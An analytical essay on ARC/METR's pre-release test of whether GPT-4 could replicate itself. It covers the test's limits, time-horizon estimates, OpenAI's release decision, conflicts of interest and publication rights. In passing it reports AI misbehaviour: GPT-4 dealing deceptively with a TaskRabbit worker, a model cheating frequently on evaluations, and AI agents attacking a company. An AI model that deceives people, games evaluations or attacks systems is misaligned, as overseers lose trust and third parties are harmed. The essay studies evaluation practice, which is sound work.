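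With the same basic scaffold, the released GPT-4 completed every task that GPT-4-early did, plus three more. In an appendix, the paper presents this as a possible example of fine-tuning unintentionally improving skills relevant to replication. The comparison cannot show that fine-tuning was the cause, because the released model could also process several times as much text at once. Each agent also attempted each task only once, and if two equally good agents differed on three tasks, there would be a one in four chance that the same agent completed all three. The team had also used one of the three extra tasks, listing the BBC's most-read articles, to develop its browsing tool.

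Whatever caused the difference, if the released model really was better than the early versions, ARC's tests before release underestimated it. The improvement was still far too small to overturn the conclusion, because the better agent failed at eight of twelve tasks that the team had chosen to be easier than replication.

Other features of the paper make its negative result more convincing. The overseers replaced the models' refusals (ten in the phishing run, or about 6% of that agent's actions), so unwillingness explains few of the failures. The team had also developed its scaffold partly on tasks that overlapped with the test tasks. This might have inflated the agents' performance, which would have made any success less convincing but does not weaken the evidence from their failures.

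The small number of attempts is a weakness. The team set the models' temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to 0 so that others could reproduce the runs. A model at this setting nearly always picks its most likely next word, so even repeated runs would have explored little beyond the first path. An agent that got stuck after one bad choice might have succeeded if it had made a different one.

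### A time horizon of 3.5 minutes

METR later tested the same release of GPT-4 on far more tasks. It had introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) as a way to express a model's ability in human terms. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take, or estimates the time where it has no reliable record. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate. If t is the time a person needs and h is the model's time horizon, the curve is:

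success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%.

In January 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of the March 2023 release of GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. It used a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its estimate with an earlier suite of 170 tasks was 5.4 minutes. For a later version of GPT-4, labelled 1106, the estimate fell from 8.5 minutes with the earlier suite to 3.6 with the new one. The choice of tasks can evidently change the estimate by a factor of two, but GPT-4's estimated time horizon was a few minutes with both suites.

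The January estimate is probably slightly too low. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting error that had tended to lower the time horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. The correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20% but affected earlier ones less, so it makes little difference to GPT-4's estimate.

A time horizon of 3.5 minutes still leaves GPT-4 a small chance of completing much longer tasks. For a task that takes a person eight hours, the curve gives a 0.7% chance of success with an assumed β of 1, and 5% with an assumed β of 0.6. Renting a server, installing a language model and building a working agent around it probably takes a skilled person hours, and a system that replicates also has to earn the money for this.

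METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear success criteria, while a system trying to replicate and survive on its own would have to deal with sign-up forms, payments and other people. METR reports that time horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. For example, models' time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. A measurement based mostly on software tasks may therefore overestimate how well GPT-4 would handle the other parts of replication.

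Better elicitation would have had to bring an enormous gain to change the conclusion. Going from 3.5 minutes to four hours is an almost 70-fold increase, while the software change that affected GPT-4o made a difference of about 1.5 times. Fine-tuning might do more than a scaffold, but METR's estimate does not show how much. Tests of GPT-4o provide some indirect evidence. OpenAI used custom training in its 2024 tests of dangerous capabilities where it considered this relevant, though it does not specify whether that included the replication tasks. It still found no successes in 100 trials. METR separately tested GPT-4o on 86 tasks and found no significant increase over GPT-4 in the abilities those tasks measure.

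### Right about GPT-4, on thin evidence

OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 was probably not yet capable of replicating itself was very likely true. The released model failed most of the easier tasks in the team's paper, and its time horizon was a few minutes. A small doubt remains about what a determined person with the weights could have got the model to do, because no published test by ARC or METR included the fine-tuning that OpenAI had called for. The doubt is small because the model's abilities were so far below what replication required.

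ARC's test before release did not establish the conclusion. ARC tested other versions of the model, without fine-tuning. OpenAI does not report the number of trials in the system card, or the result of any single task apart from the TaskRabbit exchange. Much of the evidence that now supports the conclusion came after GPT-4's release.

OpenAI turned out to be right, but that is little evidence of the test's quality. In the invented example of 2,000 models, a tester who declared every model incapable without running anything would be right 1,900 times. A good test would do better than that tester on the 100 capable models, and GPT-4 was almost certainly not that kind of model.

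This matters more as models improve, because a model is then more likely to be capable before it is tested. Kinniment and colleagues did not think their results gave good assurance about the next generation of models, such as one with a hundred times the effective computing power. METR's January 2026 table gives GPT-4 a time horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 one of 214 minutes, about 60 times as long. By May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. If a reader thinks such a model has an even chance of being capable, and the test misses half of capable models, there is still a one in three chance that the model is capable after it fails.

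## What part the evaluation played in the decision to release

ARC's result played no formal part in OpenAI's decision to release GPT-4. OpenAI has not published any promise to wait for the result or act on it, and the evaluators never claimed to have that kind of influence.

In a public comment in March 2023, the month of the release, ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, wrote that he did not think the team's evaluations for OpenAI and Anthropic yet gave convincing evidence about dangerous capabilities. He said fine-tuning might be the most important missing piece, but a lot of other work remained. He hoped that thorough evaluations would eventually inform decisions about training models as well as deploying them. For the time being, he thought the tests were best seen as practice that could help people learn to run evaluations and build institutions able to do so.

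In 2024 the team, by then called METR, responded to some confusion about whether it was an auditor by saying that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. It called the two projects informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or research collaborations, and said they did not provide meaningful oversight. The team had worked under an NDA and without the access it needed for a proper evaluation, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would inform deployment.

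Evaluators have some reason to play down a test like this, since anyone who claims to have audited a model may be blamed when it causes harm. But when Christiano made his comment, GPT-4 was the most talked-about model in the world, and a bolder claim would have brought ARC prestige. His and METR's statements are also consistent with the limits that OpenAI itself reported.

### Red teaming, pilots, evaluations and audits

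People use these four words loosely. The practical difference between them is what the developer has to do once the outsiders have finished.

| Activity | What the outsiders do | What the developer must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Look for flaws in any way they can think of | Nothing; it chooses which flaws to fix |
| Pilot | Try out a way of testing to see whether it works | Nothing; the main lesson is about the method |
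| Evaluation | Measure a particular ability by a planned procedure | Nothing, unless it has promised to act on certain results |
| Audit | Check a model or company against a standard, with a right to the access this takes | Answer for the findings, because others will rely on them |

A single test can belong to more than one category. ARC's work was an evaluation because it measured a particular ability, but ARC was also trying out a new method as part of OpenAI's red teaming programme.

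ARC did not have the kind of power over GPT-4 that a financial auditor has over a company. An auditor cannot close the company, but it can refuse to approve the accounts, and investors will find out.

OpenAI did not call the test an audit either. Its *GPT-4 System Card* says that the company "facilitated a preliminary model evaluation" by ARC, and later that it gave ARC access as part of its expert red teaming. In a footnote, OpenAI says it is working towards clearer terms than "red team", especially to avoid "false assurances".

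### What OpenAI did with its experts' findings

Red teaming in other fields visibly changed GPT-4. For example, after cybersecurity experts used it to draft phishing emails, OpenAI trained it to refuse such malicious requests and expanded its monitoring. Experts' findings also helped OpenAI decide which automated tests to build.

OpenAI describes no comparable change after ARC's test, partly because the result was negative and there was no demonstrated ability for OpenAI to suppress. OpenAI had said that a reliable judgement would need further tests, but it released GPT-4 without waiting for them, so such a judgement cannot have been a condition of release.

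OpenAI describes the release as a balance between minimising risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment. It gives no threshold that GPT-4 had to stay below. Outside evidence could inform such a decision, and ARC's result may well have reassured the people who made it, but OpenAI has not published an account of how they weighed that result.

The card does show how OpenAI treated another outside finding about the timing of the release. The company asked expert forecasters how different ways of launching GPT-4 might speed up competition between AI developers. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this effect. OpenAI reports the prediction but does not report delaying the launch by six months. The forecasters were studying a different risk, so this is weak evidence about how OpenAI would have treated a warning from ARC, but it shows that the company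 could publish an outside finding in favour of waiting and still go ahead.

ARC tested GPT-4 too late to inform the decision to train it, and possibly too late to inform the decision to share it with the first customers. On release day, OpenAI published stories about customers, such as Khan Academy and Morgan Stanley, that were already using the model. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview with the magazine Asterisk, Barnes argues that a company should have to pass a safety evaluation before it builds a much larger model, not just before it releases one, because use inside the company or by early customers could be almost as risky as general release.

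### If ARC had found that GPT-4 could replicate

No published record shows what OpenAI would have done after a positive result. It could have delayed the release, trained the model further, limited access to a few monitored customers, or released it as planned.

ARC had not settled what should follow from a positive result either. In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, a talk from shortly before the release, Barnes (2023) treats commitments as something AI companies had yet to make. She wanted companies to agree in advance to put sufficient safety measures in place if a model reached a certain concrete threshold. Each company would then feel less pressure to take risks, because it would know its competitors had accepted the same limits. She planned to write good standards, persuade friendly companies to sign up, and then ask governments to make the standards mandatory.

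Barnes also explained that the tests were not ready for that role because they were expensive and partly subjective. The evaluators could not let a model commit real crimes or spam people, so someone had to invent a plausible response from the supposed victim. For some tasks, a person also had to judge whether the model had succeeded. She did not think the expense mattered much, since a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model could spend a few percent of that on checking it. She was more worried about subjectivity, because an auditor who liked or disliked a company could bias the result. She proposed describing in as much detail as possible what the human should do, though she expected that some trust in the auditor would always be necessary.

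In June, three months after the release, Asterisk asked Barnes when an evaluator would tell a company that it could not release a model. She replied that the team was still working out how this would happen. The team's provisional threshold was whether a model could plausibly replicate itself if no human resisted. A developer of a model more capable than GPT-4 would have to show that the model was below the threshold or disclose some other argument for its safety. ARC was still drafting these rules, so they could not have governed the March release.

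When OpenAI released GPT-4, it had no written policy on severe risks. It later adopted one, the Preparedness Framework, and evaluated GPT-4o under it in 2024, according to the *GPT-4o System Card*. Even if ARC had reported that GPT-4 clearly succeeded at its tasks, OpenAI's managers would have had to decide what that meant while the launch was already in preparation.

### How others described the test

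OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, two months after the release. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he said it was important that independent experts validate OpenAI's approach to safety and that independent risk assessments inform its decisions at least in part. His example was ARC's evaluation of GPT-4.

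Altman kept the word "preliminary", but he left out the limits on ARC's access and OpenAI's call for further tests. Without those facts, a senator could reasonably have concluded that an independent body had checked the product and that OpenAI had relied on its findings. Altman's claim that such assessments inform OpenAI's decisions does not strictly contradict METR's later statement, since managers can take a result into account even when they aren't formally expected to. But Altman described a larger role for the test than Christiano had two months earlier.

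At the hearing, Altman proposed tests that a model would have to pass before deployment. As an example, he gave a test OpenAI had already used, of whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", a phrase SecurityWeek also reported. A model self-exfiltrates when it copies its own weights out of the developer's computers. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that ARC tested for self-exfiltration, since ARC's agent called a model remotely. If Altman meant ARC's evaluation, the only replication test of GPT-4 that OpenAI describes in the card, he overstated what it covered.

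The press also used the word "audit". GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* summarises Altman as saying that OpenAI engages external experts "for audits" before it releases any AI system. In the corresponding sentence of his written testimony, Altman wrote "for feedback", though he may have used the stronger word when he spoke. GeekWire's sentence does not mention ARC, but a reader who had heard of ARC's test could easily have taken it for one of these audits.

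METR's team had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023. By spring 2024, there was no public sign that it had received special access to any model since, and METR said it had no formal arrangements for access, although it wanted them. Many people in AI safety mistakenly believed that METR had continuing relationships with the leading companies and routinely received models before release.

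### Whether a weak test was better than none

Much of the early criticism was about safety, and some critics thought it reckless to let a model with unknown abilities run code on a cloud server and deal with an unsuspecting TaskRabbit worker. ARC's defenders replied that OpenAI was about to give GPT-4 to the public anyway, with far less supervision than ARC provided. Barnes explained in June that the early agent had no good way to use the internet, so a person carried out its browsing commands. That person could have stopped a recognisably harmful action.

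The same defenders argued that without ARC's test, GPT-4 would have been released with no test of this kind. The evidence mostly supports them. The card describes no other test of whether GPT-4 could replicate, and outside evaluators rarely got access to models before release even a year later. The practice Christiano hoped for also took place. ARC's team published its tasks and methods within the year, and OpenAI included replication tasks in its own tests of GPT-4o.

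ARC's test was also more generous to GPT-4 than the card indicates. According to Barnes, the evaluators sometimes had the model generate several options and a person pick the most promising. Sometimes a person corrected a particular kind of mistake, such as an invented fact, to see whether the model would then succeed or had a deeper reasoning problem. These methods were substitutes for the fine-tuning ARC could not do. She also said the team had not found ways to make the models much better at the tasks. A model that fails even with this help is probably further from success than one that fails alone, although OpenAI gives no figures for how much further.

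But the argument about the alternative assumes that OpenAI would have released GPT-4 with or without ARC. If so, the test could affect the decision only by finding something alarming. Some defenders assumed that such a finding would have stopped the release. That is plausible, because OpenAI had invited ARC in and would have found it hard to ignore a model that could copy itself, but it is still a guess, because OpenAI had not committed to stopping the release.

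Critics also say that a weak test can give unwarranted reassurance. In his testimony, for example, Altman presented a preliminary test to legislators as external validation. METR had to deny in 2024 that it had audited anything, which suggests that the misunderstanding lasted. There is much less evidence that the reassurance did harm. No record shows that OpenAI would have waited if ARC had never tested GPT-4, or that a government dropped a planned rule because of the result. In the same testimony, Altman asked Congress to consider licensing the most capable models and to ensure that companies test them internally and externally before release.

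On this evidence, ARC was right to run the test, but OpenAI was wrong to cite it as an example of external validation without stating its limits. The distinction matters most for a model like GPT-4, whose safety depended on its being unable to replicate itself. Barnes, who led the test, said the only reason to feel safe with the models of the time was that they couldn't do the dangerous things, not that they refused to. By June 2023, Barnes was saying that current models could already do many of the basic components of making money, getting resources and copying themselves to a server. A senator who had heard only that an external check had succeeded would not have expected Barnes to say this.

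## ARC's ties to OpenAI

The founder of ARC and the head of its evaluation team had both worked at OpenAI, and OpenAI decided whether they could test GPT-4 before its release. An evaluator in that position might go easy on the developer, even without meaning to. Four kinds of dependence could have this effect:

- **Personal.** The evaluators know people at the developer and may trust them or want to stay on good terms with them.
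- **Financial.** The evaluators receive money, or something worth money, from the developer or from a donor with an interest in the developer.
- **Access.** The evaluators need the developer to invite them again.
- **Selection.** The developer chooses the evaluators, so it can choose ones it expects to be lenient.

ARC depended on OpenAI mainly for access and probably took no payment from the company. Its ties to OpenAI affect how far a reader should trust the judgements ARC made in private, such as how long to keep improving a scaffold or whether a half-finished task counted as a failure. None of these ties proves that ARC was biased.

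### Former colleagues

Christiano was a researcher at OpenAI by March 2017, four years before he founded ARC. Barnes did alignment research there until 2022, the year OpenAI finished training GPT-4, so some of the people who built the model had probably been her colleagues.

Former employees may trust their old colleagues on things that a stranger would check. They may also be harder on a company they chose to leave. ARC benefited from having people who had worked at OpenAI, because they had some idea of how the company trained its models and whom to ask when something didn't work.

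A financial stake in OpenAI would be a more serious tie than having worked there, since the holder could lose money if a bad test result delayed the product. No public record appears to show whether Christiano, Barnes or anyone else on the team had one during the test, or what ARC's rule was for staff who did.

### A funder in common

ARC and OpenAI had both received money from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains its grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, at $10 million a year for three years. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. He and one other board member were to oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance, and he planned to visit about once a week.

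The same document discloses that Christiano and Dario Amodei, both then researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also discloses that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, the other company whose model ARC tested in early 2023.

Open Philanthropy began funding ARC in 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Center*, a list of grants, shows two, both for general support:

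| Recipient | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30,000,000 over three years |
| ARC | March 2022 | $265,000 |
| ARC | November 2022 | $1,250,000 over two years |

The November date comes from *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* (2022), a record from Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy. By then OpenAI had spent about three months recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4. Around the same time, after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, ARC said it would return a $1.25 million grant from the FTX Foundation. Losing that grant must have made Open Philanthropy's support more important to ARC.

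This could have influenced the test, because ARC's staff might have worried that Open Philanthropy, their funder, would dislike a result that embarrassed OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI about twenty times as much as it gave ARC, and it had planned to judge the OpenAI grant partly by whether the company became "a significant positive force" for reducing risks from AI. A finding that OpenAI was about to release a dangerous model would have counted against the grant.

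But the evidence for such pressure is thin. On the planned schedule, Open Philanthropy's payments to OpenAI ended before ARC existed. Open Philanthropy also expected its grant to be useful mostly for gaining influence over OpenAI's approach to safety, rather than for the research it funded, so it had good reason to want an accurate warning. These relationships are more likely to produce shared assumptions than favours. If the evaluator, its funder and the developer have talked to each other for years, they may all overlook the same kind of failure.

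### Payment and compute credits

METR lists the March 2023 work on GPT-4 and Claude among its partnerships with developers and says that it does not accept compensation for this work. It also says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. In an undated post in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes wrote that METR had not so far accepted payment from leading AI companies for running evaluations.

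METR made these statements after the team had left ARC, so they are not records from 2022 or 2023. But the most natural reading is that they cover the GPT-4 test, since METR counts that test as its own work. ARC very probably did not charge OpenAI for the test.

In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, its 2024 response to confusion over whether it had audited GPT-4, METR wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies had given it non-public access and compute credits to support its research. Compute credits let an evaluator run a company's models without paying the usual price. The statement gives no amounts or dates, so it is unclear whether ARC already had credits from OpenAI when it tested GPT-4.

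Credits for a test of this size would probably not have been worth enough to sway ARC. If one long run of an agent cost $25 (an invented figure), a thousand runs would cost $25,000, or 2% of Open Philanthropy's November grant. ARC could have paid that itself, but only OpenAI could provide early access to GPT-4.

Credits can also make a test more accurate, because an evaluator that pays for every run has a reason to stop after a few.

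Refusing payment may also leave an evaluator with too few people to test a model properly. Barnes explains that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at the leading AI companies, and that its recruiting depends partly on how much it can raise from donors. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), a statement by another evaluator of AI models, calls for an evaluation industry modelled on larger, well-established ones. In financial auditing, one such industry, the client pays the auditor. This works tolerably well because professional rules and regulators limit what the auditor can do to please the client. ARC had no such rules in 2022, so a fee from OpenAI would have been harder to defend than an auditor's fee from a client.

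### The next invitation

OpenAI could stop working with ARC at any time. ARC had more to lose from this than, for example, a chemist who tests a model for a few weeks and then goes back to the laboratory. ARC's evaluation team existed to test the most advanced models, and very few companies had such models.

METR's list of evaluation reports gives some idea of how much the team has relied on developers, particularly OpenAI. METR lists 15 reports from March 2023 to September 2026 and marks 12 of them as partnerships. Nine of the 15 cover at least one OpenAI model. The three that METR produced without company involvement cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download.

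After the report on GPT-4 and Claude, the next one on the list came nearly 17 months later, in August 2024, and covered GPT-4o. METR has not suggested that OpenAI was punishing it, but the gap shows that ARC could not count on another invitation after GPT-4, even if the first test had gone well.

An evaluator that loses a developer's goodwill can still test the company's models once they are on sale, and METR says it occasionally does this. But the evaluator would lose access to the versions with few safety measures and any chance to warn of dangers before release.

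Later events offer some evidence that a developer will tolerate criticism. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI invited METR to investigate, even though METR had reported weeks earlier that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated frequently. But METR was well known by then, and dropping it would have attracted attention. ARC's evaluation team was still new in 2022 and had much less protection.

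Besides wanting another invitation, ARC had an incentive to find danger. A discovery that GPT-4 could copy itself across the internet would have made the team famous and persuaded many people that its work was necessary. Barnes and Christiano had built their careers around the possibility that AI systems would become dangerous. Any bias could as easily have made them too quick to see danger as too slow.

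### How OpenAI chose ARC

OpenAI does not explain in the system card why it picked ARC for the replication tests or whether it considered anyone else. The personal ties may have helped, since a company is more likely to trust people it knows with a secret model.

A developer's choice of evaluator can distort a result even if every evaluator is honest. Some teams are better than others at getting a model to show what it can do, and a model is more likely to pass as harmless if the developer picks a team with weak methods. The developer may do this unintentionally by preferring a team that is easy to work with. Such a team may be less inclined to ask for more time or for access the developer would rather not give.

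ARC's founder had set it up to work on the dangers of advanced AI, so it would have been a strange choice for a company that only wanted approval. OpenAI may have chosen ARC simply because hardly anyone else was working on those dangers.

Selection through shared concerns was less suspicious and probably mattered more. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that its choice of experts introduced biases, and that its way of finding experts probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. Replication fits that description, because people at OpenAI, ARC and Open Philanthropy had been thinking about loss of control for years. An evaluator from a different background might have tested GPT-4 for something none of them had thought of.

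### How much a biased evaluator would matter

ARC could have favoured OpenAI without falsifying anything, by choosing tasks that were too hard, by no longer improving its scaffold once the failures looked convincing, or by deciding that a success didn't count because a person had helped. Barnes had warned about this subjectivity before the release.

The invented example of 2,000 models, of which 100 are capable of replication, shows roughly how much damage a biased evaluator could do. Suppose the biased evaluator explains away one in five of the successes it sees. With a weak test that misses half of the capable models, an honest evaluator wrongly clears 50 of them. The biased one also clears 10 of the 50 that the test caught, for a total of 60. With a strong test that misses only 5%, the honest evaluator wrongly clears five and the biased one clears 24. Both also clear the 1,900 harmless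 models.

| Test | Chance that a cleared model is capable, honest evaluator | Chance that a cleared model is capable, biased evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| Strong | 0.26% | 1.2% |

The bias has little effect on the chance that a model cleared by the weak test is dangerous, but it makes that chance nearly five times as high for the strong test. The weak test already misses many capable models, so there are fewer successes to explain away.

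ARC's test was closer to the weak one in this example, because ARC could not fine-tune the model and did not have the released version. A biased evaluator with a strong test provides better evidence here than an honest evaluator with a weak test, unless the biased evaluator dismisses nearly half of the successes it sees. If ARC was no more biased than that, OpenAI would have improved the evidence more by giving ARC better access than by finding a more independent team with the same access, though independence matters more as tests improve.

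All of this assumes a moderate bias. If an evaluator would clear any model regardless of what it found, its approval would provide no evidence, but nothing suggests that ARC was like that.

### Scarce skills and open caveats

The best defence of OpenAI's choice of ARC is that few outsiders could have done the work. There was no established test for replication, and a few companies had most of the experience with the most advanced language models. Anyone qualified had probably worked at one of those companies or knew people who had. METR still recruits from the same small group.

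This explains why ARC had ties to OpenAI, but OpenAI could have reduced the problem without replacing ARC by asking someone with no connection to either organisation to watch some of the trials or read the transcripts. Checking whether an agent really failed takes less skill than building the agent. OpenAI recruited more than 50 experts for its red teaming, so finding one or two observers should not have been hard.

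Another defence is that ARC's ties were no secret. Open Philanthropy had published its grant to OpenAI and the living arrangements in 2017, and neither Christiano nor Barnes hid their past employment. Readers who followed AI safety closely would have known most of this, but the people who most needed an independent opinion, such as legislators and ordinary customers, mostly did not follow it closely. OpenAI didn't describe ARC's staff in the system card, so these readers would have had to find the connections in other sources. Even an expert could not have looked up whether the evaluators had a financial stake in OpenAI or what their credits were worth.

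ARC's openness about the limits of its test also counts in its favour, since an evaluator trying to please OpenAI would hardly have told the public that its own work was not yet convincing. But Christiano's caveats were about missing fine-tuning and immature methods. Only a record of the runs could show whether ARC had judged a particular run fairly.

Most of the evidence that GPT-4 could not replicate comes from the ARC team, so the team's ties to OpenAI matter for its later work too. But sceptics can check that work, because Kinniment and colleagues published the full transcripts of their 48 runs later in 2023. People with no connection to OpenAI could also test the released model, and anyone who got it to replicate would have had good reason to publish the result.

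### Epoch AI and late disclosure

A later dispute over another nonprofit, Epoch AI, involved a clearer financial tie. With funding from OpenAI, Epoch had created FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI then reported its o3 model's score on FrontierMath. In January 2025 critics objected that Epoch had waited too long to disclose the funding.

According to TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025), Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that the score was legitimate and that OpenAI had not trained its model on the problems, but said Epoch could not vouch for OpenAI's results until Epoch had finished its own evaluation. AINews reports that Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu pointed to a safeguard OpenAI had supported, a holdout set of problems. The test's maker keeps these back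 to check whether a model does as well on questions the developer has never seen.

Epoch had taken money from OpenAI, while ARC apparently had not. But ARC's test left more room for bias, because someone had to judge whether its agent had succeeded at a phishing attack, whereas Epoch's mathematics problems had fixed answers. Epoch could also use a holdout set to answer doubts about its work, and ARC had nothing comparable.

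The criticism of Epoch was that people who had trusted the test learned afterwards of a fact they would have wanted to consider at the time. It did not depend on anyone showing that the score was wrong. The same complaint would apply to ARC if it had received substantial credits from OpenAI before it tested GPT-4, because METR's published acknowledgement of credits does not include a start date.

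Epoch AI's *Support us* now lists every donation of $70,000 or more with its date and amount, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. METR names many of its donors but does not give amounts beside their names.

### METR's rules today

METR now has a written conflict-of-interest policy, which it summarises as a commitment to mitigate conflicts where possible and, in its reports on companies, to disclose any that remain. Such a disclosure would have helped readers of the GPT-4 result, because the system card contained none. Under the policy, METR still decides when it has mitigated a conflict well enough not to disclose it.

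METR's rules on donations have become stricter. In her undated post, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. That could have left METR dependent on people whose employers it was evaluating. METR now says it cannot accept donations made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction.

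METR's other income comes from a wider range of sources than ARC's known early grants, and no company can cut off this money over a report it dislikes. Its donors include several foundations, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and the Audacious Project, which provided its first large-scale funding. METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

The companies still let METR use their models for free in its evaluations, research and engineering, providing what it calls "significant free tokens". Barnes says several of them give METR free access even when it is not evaluating anything. A company that withdrew this access could disrupt METR's everyday research as well as its next evaluation. Barnes cites the free access as an example of why METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

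METR has also published a set of principles for work with companies when the public might rely on that work. Its list of reports marks each evaluation as a partnership or as work without company involvement, so readers can treat a report on GPT-5 differently from one on DeepSeek-V3, which METR could evaluate without anyone's permission.

METR's own rules may keep some facts about its relationships private. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that only certain staff may see. The levels cover non-public access, relationships with AI companies, policy work and funding. METR needs such rules because a company won't share an unreleased model with an evaluator that leaks, but they also make it hard for an outsider to judge how much METR depends on any one company. For example, METR says it uses a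 significant amount of free access, but doesn't say how much of it comes from OpenAI.

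## Who decided what was published

ARC tested GPT-4 under an NDA, which limited what its staff could tell anyone else. In its 2024 statement about the test, METR wrote that the team did not have "any right or responsibility to disclose our findings to anyone outside the labs". If ARC had found that GPT-4 could copy itself, ARC could have told OpenAI, and OpenAI could have kept the finding secret.

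ARC had no right to disclose its findings without OpenAI's permission. It also had no responsibility to disclose them, so it could have stayed silent to keep on good terms with OpenAI without breaking any promise.

### OpenAI published first

OpenAI's system card, released with GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, was the first public account of ARC's test. METR dates ARC's own report on GPT-4 and Claude to 17 March.

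OpenAI chose what the first readers learned about ARC's evaluation. They learned about the TaskRabbit exchange but not the results of individual tasks. News coverage of a product is usually heaviest in its first few days, so many people who read about the evaluation probably never saw another account of it.

The three days made little difference because the result was negative. If it had been positive, customers could have used the model for those days without knowing what ARC had found. A warning would have been most useful before the release, when OpenAI could still have postponed it. But OpenAI had not yet announced GPT-4, and ARC could hardly discuss its test without revealing that the model existed.

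### What the public record leaves open

Neither ARC nor OpenAI appears to have published their agreement. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reviewed ARC's text before 17 March, whether it asked for changes, or whether ARC had agreed to OpenAI's description of its work in the system card. They also can't tell how long the restrictions lasted or whether they allowed ARC to speak to government officials.

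ARC did publish, so OpenAI either gave permission or had no power over the text. An NDA commonly stops covering a fact once the company that shared it has made it public, and on release day OpenAI disclosed ARC's involvement, its main finding and several of its tasks. ARC may therefore have been free to discuss those without permission.

The team soon revealed much more, in Barnes's June 2023 interview and in Kinniment and colleagues' paper. The paper's results for GPT-4-early agree with OpenAI's summary, so OpenAI was probably not hiding a striking success. But as far as outsiders know, ARC had no serious bad news about GPT-4, so OpenAI never had to decide whether to let ARC publish such news.

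### Four rights an evaluator can have

Whether an evaluator "can publish" depends on which of these rights it has:

- to publish anything about the evaluation at all;
- to publish without the developer's approval;
- to publish its conclusions while withholding the trade secrets behind them;
- to warn a government in confidence.

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can copy itself, but only with an unreleased tool that the developer showed the evaluator in confidence. If the evaluator needs the developer's approval to publish, the developer can keep the entire finding from the public.

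If the evaluator needs no approval but must leave out everything that depends on confidential information, it can report the runs that failed without the tool but not the ones that succeeded with it. This could be worse than publishing nothing, because readers would conclude that the model was harmless.

An evaluator with a right to publish its conclusions could say that the model can copy itself when it has better tools, without explaining how those tools work. In a confidential warning to officials, the evaluator could also explain the tools. The officials could then check the claim and perhaps act before the release, but the public would depend on what they decided to do.

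METR's phrase "anyone outside the labs" includes governments, so the GPT-4 agreement apparently gave ARC none of these rights. Whistleblower laws would probably not have helped much, because they mostly protect people who report breaches of the law, and releasing a model that could copy itself was probably legal in 2023. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom yet had a government institute for testing advanced AI, so it was not obvious whom ARC should have warned.

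### What readers can conclude from silence

When developers can block reports, models without problems also become harder to trust. Suppose evaluators test 100 models and find a serious problem in 20, and developers block ten of those reports. Of the 90 models with no published problem, ten, or about 11%, have one that the evaluators found. If the evaluators could publish every problem they found, and did, a model with no published problem could have only problems that they had missed.

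If f is the share of evaluations that find a problem, and b is the share of those reports that developers block, the chance is:

fb / (1 − f + fb)

| Share of unfavourable reports that developers block | Chance that a model with no published problem has one |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 100% | 20% |

If developers block every unfavourable report, readers learn nothing from the absence of one, so the chance stays at 20%, as it was before the tests.

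The 11% figure combines grave and minor problems, but developers have the most reason to block reports of the grave ones. Suppose that five of the 20 problems are grave and developers block all five, along with five minor ones. A model then has a 5% chance of a grave problem before the tests and a 5.6% chance if no problem is reported afterwards. The lack of a report would tell readers that minor problems were less likely, but it would not reassure them about grave ones.

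Blocking publication is a much less effective way for a developer to hide a bad result when outsiders know which models the evaluators tested. If evaluators publish a report on every model that passes, readers will notice the tested models without one and can guess why.

METR explained in February 2026 that, under its confidentiality policy, only the researchers directly involved in evaluating an unreleased model know which developer it comes from. They use an animal codename for the model, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. METR also warns its staff not to confirm that they lack access to a model, since people could then work out which models they can access.

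These rules make it hard for outsiders to notice an evaluation that ended without a report. It would not appear on METR's public list, which consists of reports. Developers could reduce the problem by letting evaluators announce every completed test once the model is on sale, even if the results stay private.

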